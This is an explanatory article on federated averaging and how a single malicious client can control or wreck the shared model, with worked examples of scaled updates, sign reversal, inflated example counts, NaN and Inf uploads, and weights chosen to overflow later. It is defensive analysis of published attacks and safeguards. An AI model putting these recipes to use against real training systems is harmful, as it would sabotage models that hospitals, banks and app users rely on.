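# Federated averaging under a single malicious client: divergence, NaN losses and the role of normalisation layers

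## Federated averaging and what one client can send

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, such as the users of a phone app or a group of hospitals. A central server sends the model to these participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result, and the server merges the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the approach and proposed the standard way of merging, federated averaging (FedAvg), in which the server takes a weighted average of the returned models. They had phones in mind, because the text and photos on a phone are useful for training a keyboard or photo app but often too private to upload. Phones also have fast processors and slow upload connections, so it is more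 efficient to compute a lot on the device and send little. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks, list later uses including Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank.

The server never sees a client's data, so it cannot check an update by repeating the client's training. McMahan and colleagues noted that a deployed system would meet clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates", but left them out of their study. Corrupted updates are a serious problem for FedAvg because a single one can move a plain average by any amount.

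### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written here as a vector $w$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $F_k(w)$ is the model's average loss (its error score) on them. Training aims to minimise the average loss over all examples, wherever they sit:

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w), \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

The client weights in FedAvg come from counting every example equally, so a client with twice the data has twice the influence. Round $t$ runs as follows.

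1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients, the set $S_t$, and sends each of them the global model $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client cuts its data into batches of $B$ examples and goes through all of them $E$ times. For every batch $b$ it takes one step of gradient descent, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest.
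3. The client uploads the model it ends with, $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The server replaces the global model with the weighted average of the uploads.

In symbols, with $n$ now counting only the examples of the clients in $S_t$, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

(The conference version of McMahan and colleagues' pseudocode writes this sum over all $K$ clients, although only the chosen ones have returned anything. Working code gets round the difficulty by dividing at the end. The averaging routine in NVIDIA FLARE, a federated learning framework, adds up weight times value for each reply and then divides by the sum of the weights it received, as NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.aggregators.weighted_aggregation_helper* shows.)

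It is often handier to work with the update, the difference between what a client received and what it returned: $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Put $w_t + \Delta_k$ into the average in place of $w_{t+1}^k$. The weights sum to one, so $w_t$ comes out in front:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

Apart from rounding, the two forms are the same algorithm, and the choice between them makes no difference to an attacker. Many papers on attacks simplify the weights. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, for example, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) give every client the same amount of data, so that each weight is $1/K$, and have every client take part in every round.

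FedSGD is older and simpler than FedAvg. Each client computes one gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$ and uploads it, and the server takes the step, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$. McMahan and colleagues developed FedAvg from this by noticing that the result is identical if each client takes the step locally and the server averages the resulting models. Each client can then take several steps before the server averages, and FedSGD becomes the special case with $E = 1$ and the whole local dataset as one batch. (Li and colleagues use the name FedSGD a little differently, for one gradient on one small batch.) The extra local work greatly reduces communication. On handwritten digits split evenly at random over 100 clients, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy, and 20 rounds of FedAvg with about 300 local steps per client per round.

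The distinction between FedSGD and FedAvg matters when reading the attack literature, since Zhang and colleagues assign seven of the eight model-poisoning attacks they review to FedSGD and only one to FedAvg. In FedSGD the server multiplies the vector a client sends by the learning rate, which is typically small, whereas FedAvg averages the client's update without this scaling. An attacker who can choose the size of the vector can cancel the learning rate, so I don't think it offers much protection.

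When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result was far worse than either model. When the two models started from the same parameters, the average was better than both. FedAvg starts every client from the same parameters in each round and so relies on the returned models being fairly close together, but the averaging formula does not ensure that they are.

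### What an upload contains

The client in *Quickstart PyTorch*, the introductory tutorial for the open-source framework Flower, sends back the model's `state_dict` and a short record of metrics, including the number of examples it trained on. A `state_dict` is the dictionary in which PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, stores the parameters that training adjusts and also "registered buffers", which are numbers that the model uses but gradient descent does not change (PyTorch, 2020). The usual example of a buffer comes from batch normalisation.

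Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) is a layer that recentres and rescales activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer of a network to the next. For each feature, or each channel of an image network, it takes the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over the current batch (in an image network, over all positions in all images of the batch) and computes

$$y = \gamma\, \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta .$$

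$\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, by default 0.00001, that keeps the denominator away from zero. During training the layer also keeps a running mean and variance. After each batch it moves the running mean a little towards the batch mean, $\mu_{run} \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu_{run} + m\,\mu_B$, and updates the variance in the same way. In PyTorch, $m$ is 0.1 by default (*Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*). In evaluation, when the model is in use and no longer learning, the layer normalises with these stored values instead of the batch's own. They are buffers, so the client's upload includes them. According to *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (Guerraoui, Pinot and colleagues, 2024), most existing implementations simply average them across clients.

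Layer normalisation uses the same kind of formula but takes its mean and variance over the features of a single example, so the other examples in the batch do not affect the result. It keeps no running statistics and does the same computation in training and evaluation.

Group normalisation also works on one example at a time. It splits the channels into groups and computes one mean and one variance for each group across all image positions. It too keeps no running statistics, so a client whose network has only layer or group normalisation uploads the learned scales and shifts but no stored means or variances.

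The example count is a single number that sets the client's weight in the average. Flower's tutorial client reports the length of its own dataset, and the server code in Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* uses that number as the weight. By default, NVIDIA FLARE weights by the number of local training steps, which the client in NVIDIA's *Hello PyTorch with Job API* also reports itself. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, built an attack in which a client gains weight by overstating the size of its dataset. If ten clients hold 600 examples each, each has weight 0.1. If one of them reports 60,000, its weight rises to about 0.92 and every other client's falls below 0.01. The false count therefore also changes how the server treats the honest updates. *Federated Learning* (2021), a survey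 from the viewpoint of signal processing, describes this problem as peculiar to the federated setting.

### What the server can check without the data

The server knows the model's architecture, so it can check the form of an upload completely. It can check the values only in part.

| Part of the upload | The server can check | The server cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Names, shapes and number types | That they match the global model | (nothing left over) |
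| Trained parameters | That every value is finite; how far they lie from $w_t$ | That training on real data produced them |
| BatchNorm running statistics | That they are finite and no variance is negative | That they describe the client's activations |
| Example count | That it is positive and below some cap | That the client has that many examples |

A system may not carry out all of these checks. Flower's *[200] SERVERAPP_STRATEGY_PRECONDITION_UNMET* error covers only faults in the format of replies: a wrong number of records, keys that differ between replies, or a missing weight. NVIDIA's averaging code allows for homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers it cannot read, but also prevents it from checking them for bad values.

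A floating-point value is finite if it is neither Inf nor NaN, the two kinds of special value that the IEEE 754 standard reserves for results that ordinary numbers cannot represent. Computers commonly store parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the largest finite value in that format is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Inf, positive or negative, represents a value too large for the format or the result of dividing a non-zero number by zero. NaN, "not a number", represents a result with no defined value, such as 0/0, Inf minus Inf or the square root of a negative number. An array full of NaN can still have the right name, shape and type, so it passes any check of those properties. Almost any sum or product that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so a single NaN can spread. Comparisons of size with NaN are always false, so a server that rejects an update if its length is greater than 10 will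 let a NaN update through. The server can stop such an update by accepting only those whose length is at most 10.

### The malicious client

In distributed computing, a Byzantine machine is one that may behave arbitrarily. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to training models on many machines. In its model, the server is reliable and the honest machines compute true estimates of the gradient, while a Byzantine machine proposes an arbitrary vector. The Byzantine machine also has access to the rule the server uses to combine the vectors and to the vectors all the other machines have sent. Li and colleagues extend the definition to FedAvg by replacing the malicious client's update with a star that stands for arbitrary values.

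Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge gives a worst case, which is useful for proving that a defence holds. A real client knows less. It receives the global model, including its architecture. If the server picks it in two consecutive rounds, it can subtract the first global model from the second to get the last aggregate update, which includes its own contribution. It does not normally see the other clients' updates before sending its own, but some attacks need them. "A Little Is Enough" hides a small shift within the natural spread of the honest updates, and inner product manipulation sends a negative multiple of their mean. Other attacks do not need those updates. A sign-flipping client reverses its own gradient, a noise attacker sends random numbers, and a client can send NaN.

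Shi and colleagues also separate attacks by what the client tampers with. A client can falsify its training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then train normally, or it can alter the parameters directly. False data affects the update only through a limited number of gradient steps, which usually restrains the update's size, whereas a client that edits its parameters can send any value the number format allows. Most of the extreme effects of a single client depend on editing the parameters directly.

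Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack tries to ruin the model's overall performance, by stopping training from converging or by lowering accuracy. A backdoor attack tries to keep the model working well except on inputs with a certain trigger, which get the answer the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker on it for a speed limit sign. A drop in the model's ordinary accuracy would expose the backdoor, so the attacker has reason to keep the update modest. An untargeted attacker has no such reason, and attacks that cause divergence and NaN losses are of this untargeted kind.

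How much one client can do depends on how often the server selects it. If the server randomly selects 10 of 100 clients each round, a given client takes part in one round in ten on average and has about a 12% chance of missing the first twenty rounds. Experiments in which every client takes part in every round give the attacker far more opportunities to send updates. The server can compute the average without knowing which client sent each update, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that updates could be sent without identifying information through a network such as Tor. This would make it hard for the server to tell which client to exclude.

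None of this requires bad intent. Blanchard and colleagues count crashes, computation errors, stalled processes and biased samples of data among the causes of Byzantine behaviour, and Li and colleagues add faulty communication. NaN is especially easy to send by accident. A learning rate that suits most clients may be too high for one with unusual data, whose parameters then grow until they overflow. A loading script may also read an empty table cell as NaN, and the first batch that contains it puts NaN in the gradient. Flower's tutorial client returns its `state_dict` after training without checking the values, so an honest client running that code would send the NaN to the server. An undetected failure that produces a well-formed reply does more harm than a missing reply or a reported error. Blanchard and colleagues' server treats a missing vector as zero, and Flower's server leaves out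 replies that report an error.

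## The proof that one client can set the average

An average changes in proportion to each of its inputs, so anyone who controls one input and can make it as large as they like controls the result. Blanchard and colleagues state this in a short lemma, which covers every rule that multiplies the clients' vectors by fixed numbers and adds them up, including the plain average and the weighted average of FedAvg.

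### The lemma

Suppose the server receives vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and combines them as

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i ,$$

where every $\lambda_i$ is a fixed number other than zero. Let $U$ be any vector of the same length. Client $n$ can then make $F$ equal to $U$ by sending

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left( U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i \right).$$

Multiplying $V_n$ by $\lambda_n$ and adding the other clients' terms cancels those terms and leaves $U$. The proof does not depend on the loss, the training data, the network or how the honest clients produced their vectors, so it holds for both IID and non-IID data.

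Blanchard and colleagues stated their lemma for gradients. In FedAvg, the vectors are the updates $\Delta_k$ and the weights are $n_k/n$, and Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) restate the lemma in that form in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*. A client that wants the next global model to be some model $T$ aims for $U = T - w_t$, which it can compute because the server has just sent it $w_t$. If the server also averages BatchNorm's running statistics, the client can choose those too.

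The algebra covers a single round. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from it that one client can prevent convergence, but to do so the client must either repeat the attack or choose a $U$ from which later training does not recover.

### Ten clients and one parameter

Take ten clients of equal weight, so that each $\lambda_i$ is 0.1, and follow one parameter of the model. Nine honest clients each send an update of 0.1, and the tenth wants the average to be −5. The formula tells it to send

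$$\frac{1}{0.1}\,(-5 - 9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1) = -50.9 .$$

The ten updates then add up to 0.9 − 50.9 = −50, and their average is −5.

The formula requires the other clients' updates, which a real client does not normally see in time, but this matters very little here. If the tenth client knows nothing about the others, it can assume they all sent zero and send −50. The average is then −4.91, which misses the target of −5 by 0.09. That error is the honest clients' contribution to the average, so it stays the same however far away the target is. With a target of −5,000, the average is −4,999.91. The error may matter to an attacker that wants to install one particular model, but not to one that only wants to ruin the model.

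A client that wants precision can estimate what the others will send. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues observe that updates become small and change little from round to round as training nears convergence. A client that took part in the last round can subtract its own contribution from the change in the global model and use the remainder as a forecast. Suppose nine honest clients each sent 0.12 last time and send 0.1 now. To set the average to −5, the attacker sends −51.08, and the actual average is −5.018.

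A malicious client can also multiply by $1/\lambda_n$ to plant a backdoor. In the "explicit boosting" attack that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe, the client trains a model to give chosen wrong answers, then multiplies its update by this factor so that averaging shrinks the update back to its original size.

If there are more honest clients, the attacker can still set the average by sending a larger update. With 1,000 equal clients, the attacker in the example would send about −5,000 instead of −50. However, a server that checks the size of updates would find the larger one easier to spot.

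### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this fragility by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the average of $K$ equally weighted updates it is $1/K$, as Li and colleagues note. This is the lowest possible value, because an attacker must corrupt at least one input. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, and in the ten-client example it stays at 0.1 whatever the tenth client sends.

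*Fault Tolerant ML* (Dahan and Levy, 2024) grades aggregation rules by a constant $c$. The expected squared distance between a rule's output and the mean of the honest vectors must be at most $c$ times a measure of how much the honest vectors vary. The paper lists a finite constant for the median and several other robust rules, and puts a dash for the average. No finite constant works for the average because if one of $m$ workers sends the honest mean plus a vector $z$, the average differs from the honest mean by $z/m$, and the attacker can make $z$ arbitrarily long without changing how much the honest vectors vary.

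### Reversing the direction of training

An attacker can also stop training with an average that looks quite small. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, give an example. Let $g$ be the true gradient, which each honest worker's vector $v_i$ equals on average. The first $n-1$ workers are honest, and the last one sends

$$-g - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} v_i .$$

The honest vectors cancel, and the average is $-g/n$. Its inner product with the true gradient $g$ is $-\lVert g \rVert^2/n$, which is negative because the two vectors point in opposite directions. Gradient descent subtracts the average from the model, so each step goes uphill on the loss and is $1/n$ of the usual size.

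Xie and colleagues use the example to show that averaging fails under a broad failure model, in which the corrupted values can come from different workers in different coordinates. The example also applies to a single malicious client, because all its corrupted values come from one worker. Xie and colleagues conclude that training will not converge to critical points, where the gradient is zero. This is slightly too strong, because an uphill path can end at a maximum, which is also a critical point, though not a useful one for training a model.

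The same three researchers generalised the idea a year later. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argued that defences had concentrated on keeping the aggregate within some distance of the honest mean, when gradient descent depends on its direction. Their inner product manipulation attack sends a negative multiple of the honest vectors' mean. To see how large the multiple must be against a plain average, let $M$ of $K$ equally weighted clients be malicious, let $\mu$ be the mean of the honest updates, and let each attacker send $-\epsilon\mu$. The average is

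$$\frac{(K-M)\mu - M\epsilon\mu}{K} = \frac{K - M(1+\epsilon)}{K}\,\mu .$$

The fraction in front of $\mu$ turns negative when

$$\epsilon > \frac{K}{M} - 1 .$$

With 20 clients and one attacker, the threshold is $\epsilon = 19$, where the attacker cancels the honest updates and the model does not change. Li and colleagues ran the attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 100$. The smaller value multiplies the honest mean by 0.925, which slows training a little. The larger one multiplies it by −4.05, so the model takes a step about four times the usual length in the wrong direction. Flipping the sign of a typical update corresponds to $\epsilon = 1$ and reduces the average by a tenth. In the 2018 counterexample, an attacker facing honest vectors that all equal $g$ would send $-ng$, so $\epsilon = n$, just past the threshold of $n-1$.

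Shi and colleagues describe a client that sends the opposite of the others' combined updates, and suggest that accuracy can then fall to 0%. The effect depends on what the clients upload. If they upload differences from the global model, cancelling them leaves that model unchanged. If they upload whole models, cancelling them sets every parameter of the global model to zero. The model then gives the same output for every input, so it would score about 10% on a balanced test with ten classes.

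Repeating the reversed step can make the model diverge. Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and a quadratic loss whose minimum is at zero, and a round of honest training changes $w$ to $0.9w$. If the attacker multiplies the average update by −4.05, $w$ becomes $1.405w$ instead. The honest clients then start further from the minimum and send larger corrections, which the attacker multiplies again. After 50 rounds, $w$ is about 24 million times as far from the minimum as it was at the start. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and the mean FedAvg update only roughly follows the gradient because it adds up many local steps, so one reversed update may not raise the loss. But the feedback only requires honest updates to grow as the model gets worse.

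### Gaining weight with a false example count

Clients in FedAvg rarely have equal weights. If an attacker's weight is $p$ and the honest clients share the remaining $1-p$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $\epsilon > 1/p - 1$. To push the average to a chosen value, the attacker must scale its vector by about $1/p$. An attacker with more weight can therefore do the same damage with a smaller vector.

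The lemma treats the weights as fixed, but Flower and NVIDIA FLARE both take them from numbers that the clients report. Suppose nine honest clients have 1,000 examples each and a tenth client claims 91,000. The tenth client then has 91,000 of 100,000 examples, a weight of 91%. To bring the average to −5 when the others send 0.1, it needs to send about −5.5, compared with −50.9 if all clients had equal weight. To reverse the direction of training, it only needs to send an update that points the opposite way and is about a tenth as long as the honest mean ($\epsilon > 0.099$). A server that checks only the length of updates would not flag it.

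Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested such false counts. In one experiment, 100 clients shared the 60,000 training images of the MNIST handwritten-digit set, and a single attacker declared ten million samples. If the server accepts that number, the attacker holds more than 99% of the weight. In one of the attacks, the attacker returned the global model with every sign reversed. As long as honest clients stay close to the model they received, $w_t$, the new global model is roughly $(1-2p)\,w_t$, where $p$ is the attacker's share of the weight. An attacker with 10% of the weight shrinks the model by a fifth, and one with 99% comes close to reversing every parameter. Accuracy degraded quickly, even when the server replaced the mean with a weighted median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before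 averaging. Both rules rely on attackers holding a limited share of the weight, and the false count let the attacker exceed that limit.

Portnoy and colleagues cap the declared counts. The server assumes that at most some fraction of the clients is malicious, say 10%, and picks the highest cap at which the 10% of clients with the largest counts hold no more than half the total weight. Ignoring the counts would also stop a client from gaining weight by lying, but it made the model less accurate when there was no attacker, especially under the median. The cap restores the protection that a median gives, but the lemma still applies to an average because the attacker keeps some weight.

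Even an honest client can have a large weight. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, studied a skin-lesion dataset from six medical centres, one of which holds 53.4% of the training images and another 1.9%. The median of the centres' updates can normally withstand one bad centre in six. If the server weights the median by data, the largest centre alone determines its value, even when every centre is honest. The convergence guarantee in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) has a similar condition, requiring both the fraction of malicious clients and their fraction of the samples to be small. Malkani assumes that centres report their dataset sizes truthfully, and notes that inflated sizes would make weighted rules fail sooner.

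For the average, weight changes only how hard the attacker has to push:

| Malicious client | Weight | Multiplication needed to set the average | $\epsilon$ needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 equal clients | 1% | 100 | 99 |
| Smallest centre in Malkani's skin-lesion data | 1.9% | about 53 | about 52 |
| One of 20 equal clients | 5% | 20 | 19 |
| One of 10 equal clients | 10% | 10 | 9 |
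| Largest centre in the same data | 53.4% | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Client claiming 91,000 of 100,000 examples | 91% | 1.10 | 0.10 |

The largest centre needs an $\epsilon$ below 1. If its update resembles the mean of the others, it can reverse training by flipping the update's sign.

### Limits of the argument

The lemma assumes that a client can send a vector of any size. Some systems prevent this by restricting what clients send. In the version of distillation-based federated learning studied in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024), clients send predictions on a public dataset instead of parameters. Each prediction is a list of class probabilities that are non-negative and sum to one, so one of ten equally weighted clients can change the average probability of a class by at most 0.1.

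A server can limit parameter updates by clipping them, which means shortening any update longer than some length $\tau$. One client in ten then contributes at most $\tau/10$ to the average in a round. This prevents a sudden jump but does not guarantee that training converges. The honest updates shrink as the model approaches a minimum, but the attacker can keep sending updates of length $\tau$. The threshold for ten clients is 9, so the attacker can reverse the average once the mean honest update is shorter than $\tau/9$. It can therefore keep the model at some distance from the minimum indefinitely. *Fall of Empires* makes the same general point about defences that only bound the aggregate's distance from the honest mean.

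In Dahan and Levy's analysis, the server keeps the model itself within a bounded set. If a step takes the parameters outside the set, the server moves them back to the nearest point in it. The server also uses a robust aggregation rule. With a plain average instead, the bound would still stop the parameters from growing without limit, but one client could choose any point inside the set. The largest 32-bit number is also a limit in principle, but it is far too high to protect a model.

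Client sampling leaves the attacker out of some rounds. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) consider a server that samples one client in each of $T$ rounds. If $b$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the chance of never sampling a malicious client is $(1-b/n)^T$. With one attacker among 100 clients and 500 rounds, this chance is below 0.7%. Sampling more clients per round includes the attacker more often.

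Sampling also gives the attacker more weight whenever the server picks it. One client among 100 has a weight of 1% if all take part, but 10% in a sample of ten. Averaged over many rounds its weight is still 1%, so sampling does not reduce a steady, mild pull on the model. Sampling can also weaken a robust rule, because a small sample may by chance contain a malicious majority even when most clients are honest, though a single attacker can be a majority only in a sample of one.

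It is less clear whether one round is enough to cause lasting damage. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expect the distortion from a one-off attack to last only a few epochs, possibly just one. Allouah and colleagues assume the worst case and do not guarantee convergence once a malicious client has controlled a round. In the quadratic example, honest training removes a tenth of the error per round, so it would reduce any displacement a hundredfold in 44 rounds. If the attacker had moved the parameter to $10^{30}$, honest training would need about 656 rounds to bring it back to 1.

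Neural networks may not recover at all, and the attacker can cause this without enormous numbers. Suppose it sets every parameter to zero in a network that has no normalisation layers and whose hidden units output zero for an input of zero. The gradient for the last layer's weights is zero because it is proportional to the hidden units' outputs, and the gradients for earlier layers are zero because they pass backwards through zero weights. Honest training can then change only the output layer's biases, so the network keeps giving the same output for every input. To do this in one round, the attacker would have to cancel the honest updates exactly. If it only estimated them, it would leave small non-zero weights from which training might slowly start again. It is therefore reasonable to expect FedAvg to recover quickly from a modest displacement, particularly late in training, but not from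 every displacement.

### What a defence has to change

The attack works because the server adds the client's vector with a weight that does not depend on its contents, and does not limit its size. A defence has to change one of these conditions or keep the client out of the average. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server could cancel the attack by giving the malicious client a weight of zero, but would first have to identify it. Clipping limits the vector's size, while medians and selection rules such as Krum replace the fixed-weight sum. In a small consortium, the members might instead exclude a participant they do not trust before training starts. Averaging is then safe as long as all the remaining clients are honest.

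More local training does not protect an average from a malicious client, because the lemma holds whatever vectors the honest clients send. In Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, honest clients take several local steps before replying, while a malicious one "may send an arbitrary value" without taking any. They find that, with carefully chosen step sizes, extra local steps can reduce the error that malicious clients cause, because each honest update then averages out more of the noise in its gradients. This result does not carry over to an average, because it relies on the server using a robust rule, whose error is bounded in terms of how much the honest updates differ from each other.

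A malicious client can ignore a smaller client-side learning rate. If the server multiplies the average by a step size $\gamma$, each weight $\lambda_i$ becomes $\gamma\lambda_i$, and the attacker can cancel $\gamma$ just as it can cancel the learning rate in FedSGD. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the attacker in the ten-client example would send −5,000.9 to move the parameter by −5. An attacker that did not know $\gamma$ might miss its target, but it could still send a number large enough to wreck the model. A small step size slows an attacker only if something else limits the size of its update.

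## How a poisoned update becomes a NaN loss

The lemma treats updates as exact numbers, but a computer stores each parameter in two, four or eight bytes, so a value can be too large to fit. A malicious client can exploit this to turn the loss into NaN. It can send NaN or Inf directly, send finite weights so large that the model overflows when a client next runs it, or reverse the average round after round until the parameters become too large to store.

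### Floating-point limits and rules

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent sets how large the number can get, and the fraction sets how many digits it keeps. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the limits of the common formats. The last column below gives the square root of each limit because many calculations square their inputs.

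| Format | Largest finite value | Largest $x$ for which $e^x$ is finite | Largest number with a finite square |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 65,504 | 11.0 | about 256 |
| bfloat16 | $3.39 \times 10^{38}$ | 88.7 | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| float32 | $3.40 \times 10^{38}$ | 88.7 | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| float64 | $1.80 \times 10^{308}$ | 710 | about $1.3 \times 10^{154}$ |

The exact float16 limit comes from the *Type Info* page in the documentation for OneFlow, a deep-learning framework. Float16 and bfloat16 both take two bytes, but bfloat16 uses more of its bits for the exponent. This gives it almost the same range as float32, but only two or three significant digits.

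A result too large for the format overflows to Inf, and this can happen partway through a calculation even when the final answer would fit. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a vector with two entries of $10^{20}$. Its length is about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$, which float32 can hold, but computing it involves squaring the entries to get $10^{40}$, which float32 cannot hold, so PyTorch returns Inf. The same page warns that one device may return a finite number where another returns Inf or NaN, because they add numbers in different orders or with different precision. The same global model could therefore work on one honest client's phone and fail on another's.

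Inf mostly behaves like a very large number. Inf plus 5 is Inf, and 5 divided by Inf is zero. Operations that have no single answer, such as 0 × Inf, Inf/Inf, Inf − Inf and 0/0, give NaN. The case of 0 × Inf is easy to overlook. Under the standard, IEEE (2019), Inf times a number is Inf only if the number is not zero, but *ATTNChecker* (2024), a paper on hardware errors in language-model training, describes Inf times any number as Inf. Neural networks readily produce 0 × Inf because they contain many zeros, such as the black pixels of an image.

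According to GNU's manual for the C language, basic arithmetic on a NaN always gives a NaN. Some other operations do not. In Intel's *Nios II Custom Instruction User Guide*, the minimum or maximum of a NaN and an ordinary number is the ordinary number. Averaging uses only multiplication, addition and division, so a NaN in any input makes the average NaN. The program doesn't crash, because under IEEE's default rules the processor returns the NaN or Inf, raises a status flag and continues.

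A server cannot remove a NaN by giving its sender a weight of zero, because 0 × NaN is NaN. NVIDIA FLARE's averaging code does not check that values are finite before multiplying them by their weights, so a client with a weight of zero could still fill the result with NaN, even an honest one that reports zero examples and returns a broken model. The server has to leave such an upload out of the sum.

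### Sending NaN or Inf outright

The *NaN* page of Krum, a research library that shares its name with the Krum selection rule, documents the simplest version of the attack. The function takes the list of honest gradients, copies the shape, number type and device of the first one, and returns vectors filled with NaN. It does not use the honest gradients' values, so a real client could do the same. The library offers the attack as a baseline test of whether an aggregation rule "detects, rejects, or propagates non-finite inputs", and its *Attacks* page lists the target as "simple aggregators".

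In the library's example, Krum's *Average* takes two honest gradients, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and returns their mean, (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). With the malicious gradient (NaN, NaN, NaN) added, it returns (NaN, NaN, NaN). The baseline mean in FedLib, another research library, would return the same result because it stacks and averages the vectors without checking them.

In FedAvg the attack then runs as follows.

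1. The server averages the uploads, and every parameter of the new global model is NaN.
2. At the start of the next round, the server sends this model to the clients it has picked.
3. Each client runs its first batch through the model, which multiplies every input by NaN, so every output is NaN.
4. The client computes the loss from these outputs and gets NaN.

Accuracy alone may not show that a model's outputs have become NaN. A program predicts the class with the highest output, and common libraries such as NumPy treat NaN as the highest value and return the position of the first one. A model whose outputs are all NaN therefore predicts the first class for every input and scores 10% on a balanced test with ten classes, much like a model that has learned nothing.

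One NaN parameter in the upload is usually enough to make the loss NaN. *NaN-Propagation* (2025), which uses NaN to trace which inputs of a program affect which outputs, notes that when a matrix containing a single NaN multiplies a vector, only one output should become NaN. Some older libraries make the whole output vector NaN. In a fully connected network, every unit in the next layer takes in the NaN output, so the NaN spreads in either case. A NaN in the last layer at first affects the score of only one class, but converting scores into probabilities means dividing by a sum over all classes, so every probability becomes NaN.

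The spread can be slower in a language model. The model usually stores one row of parameters for each word and looks up only the rows it needs, without multiplying the others by zero. If the attacker puts NaN in the row for a rare word and the model uses these rows only for its input, clients whose text lacks the word compute a normal loss. The first client whose text contains it gets a NaN loss, and its gradient carries the NaN into the rest of the model. Judged from the server, this honest client appears to be the source of the problem.

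A malicious client can also attack through its example count. If the server accepts floating-point counts and a client reports NaN, the total weight becomes NaN, and dividing by it makes every parameter NaN, even if the client's model was good. Storing the counts as integers prevents this. A round in which every count is zero can also produce NaN, because the division is then 0/0. TensorFlow Federated, Google's framework for federated learning, has an optional guard against this zero division in its weighted mean.

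An Inf update also produces a NaN loss, but one step later. The *Infinity* attack in ByzFL, a third research library, sends positive infinity in every coordinate, so the average and the global model both become Inf. When a client feeds in an image with a black pixel, the first layer computes 0 × Inf and gets NaN. If no input is zero, the outputs may all reach the end of the network as Inf, and the usual formula for turning them into probabilities then subtracts Inf from Inf, which also gives NaN.

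### Finite weights that overflow in the forward pass

A check that every uploaded value is finite stops all of these uploads, but it misses large finite weights. These overflow only during the forward pass, when a client runs the model from input to output.

Suppose an attacker has set every weight in an image classifier with one hidden layer to $10^{20}$. As one of ten equally weighted clients, it had to send about $10^{21}$ for each weight, which is well within the range of float32.

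1. Each hidden unit multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds the products. For an image with 100 white pixels of value 1 and the rest black, the sum is $10^{22}$.
2. The unit's activation function replaces negative values with zero, which leaves $10^{22}$ as it is.
3. The output layer multiplies $10^{22}$ by $10^{20}$. The product, $10^{42}$, is too large for float32, so the score of every class is Inf.
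4. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, first subtracts the largest score from each of them. Inf − Inf is NaN.
5. The loss here is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. The logarithm of NaN is NaN.

If the output layer had weights of both signs, step 3 could add Inf to −Inf and produce NaN even before the softmax. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, in image networks, Inf appeared where large activations accumulated, for example in convolutional and linear layers, and NaN appeared where several Infs were added together, for example in BatchNorm. The cause was flipped bits in the hardware, not an attacker, but the arithmetic after the fault is the same.

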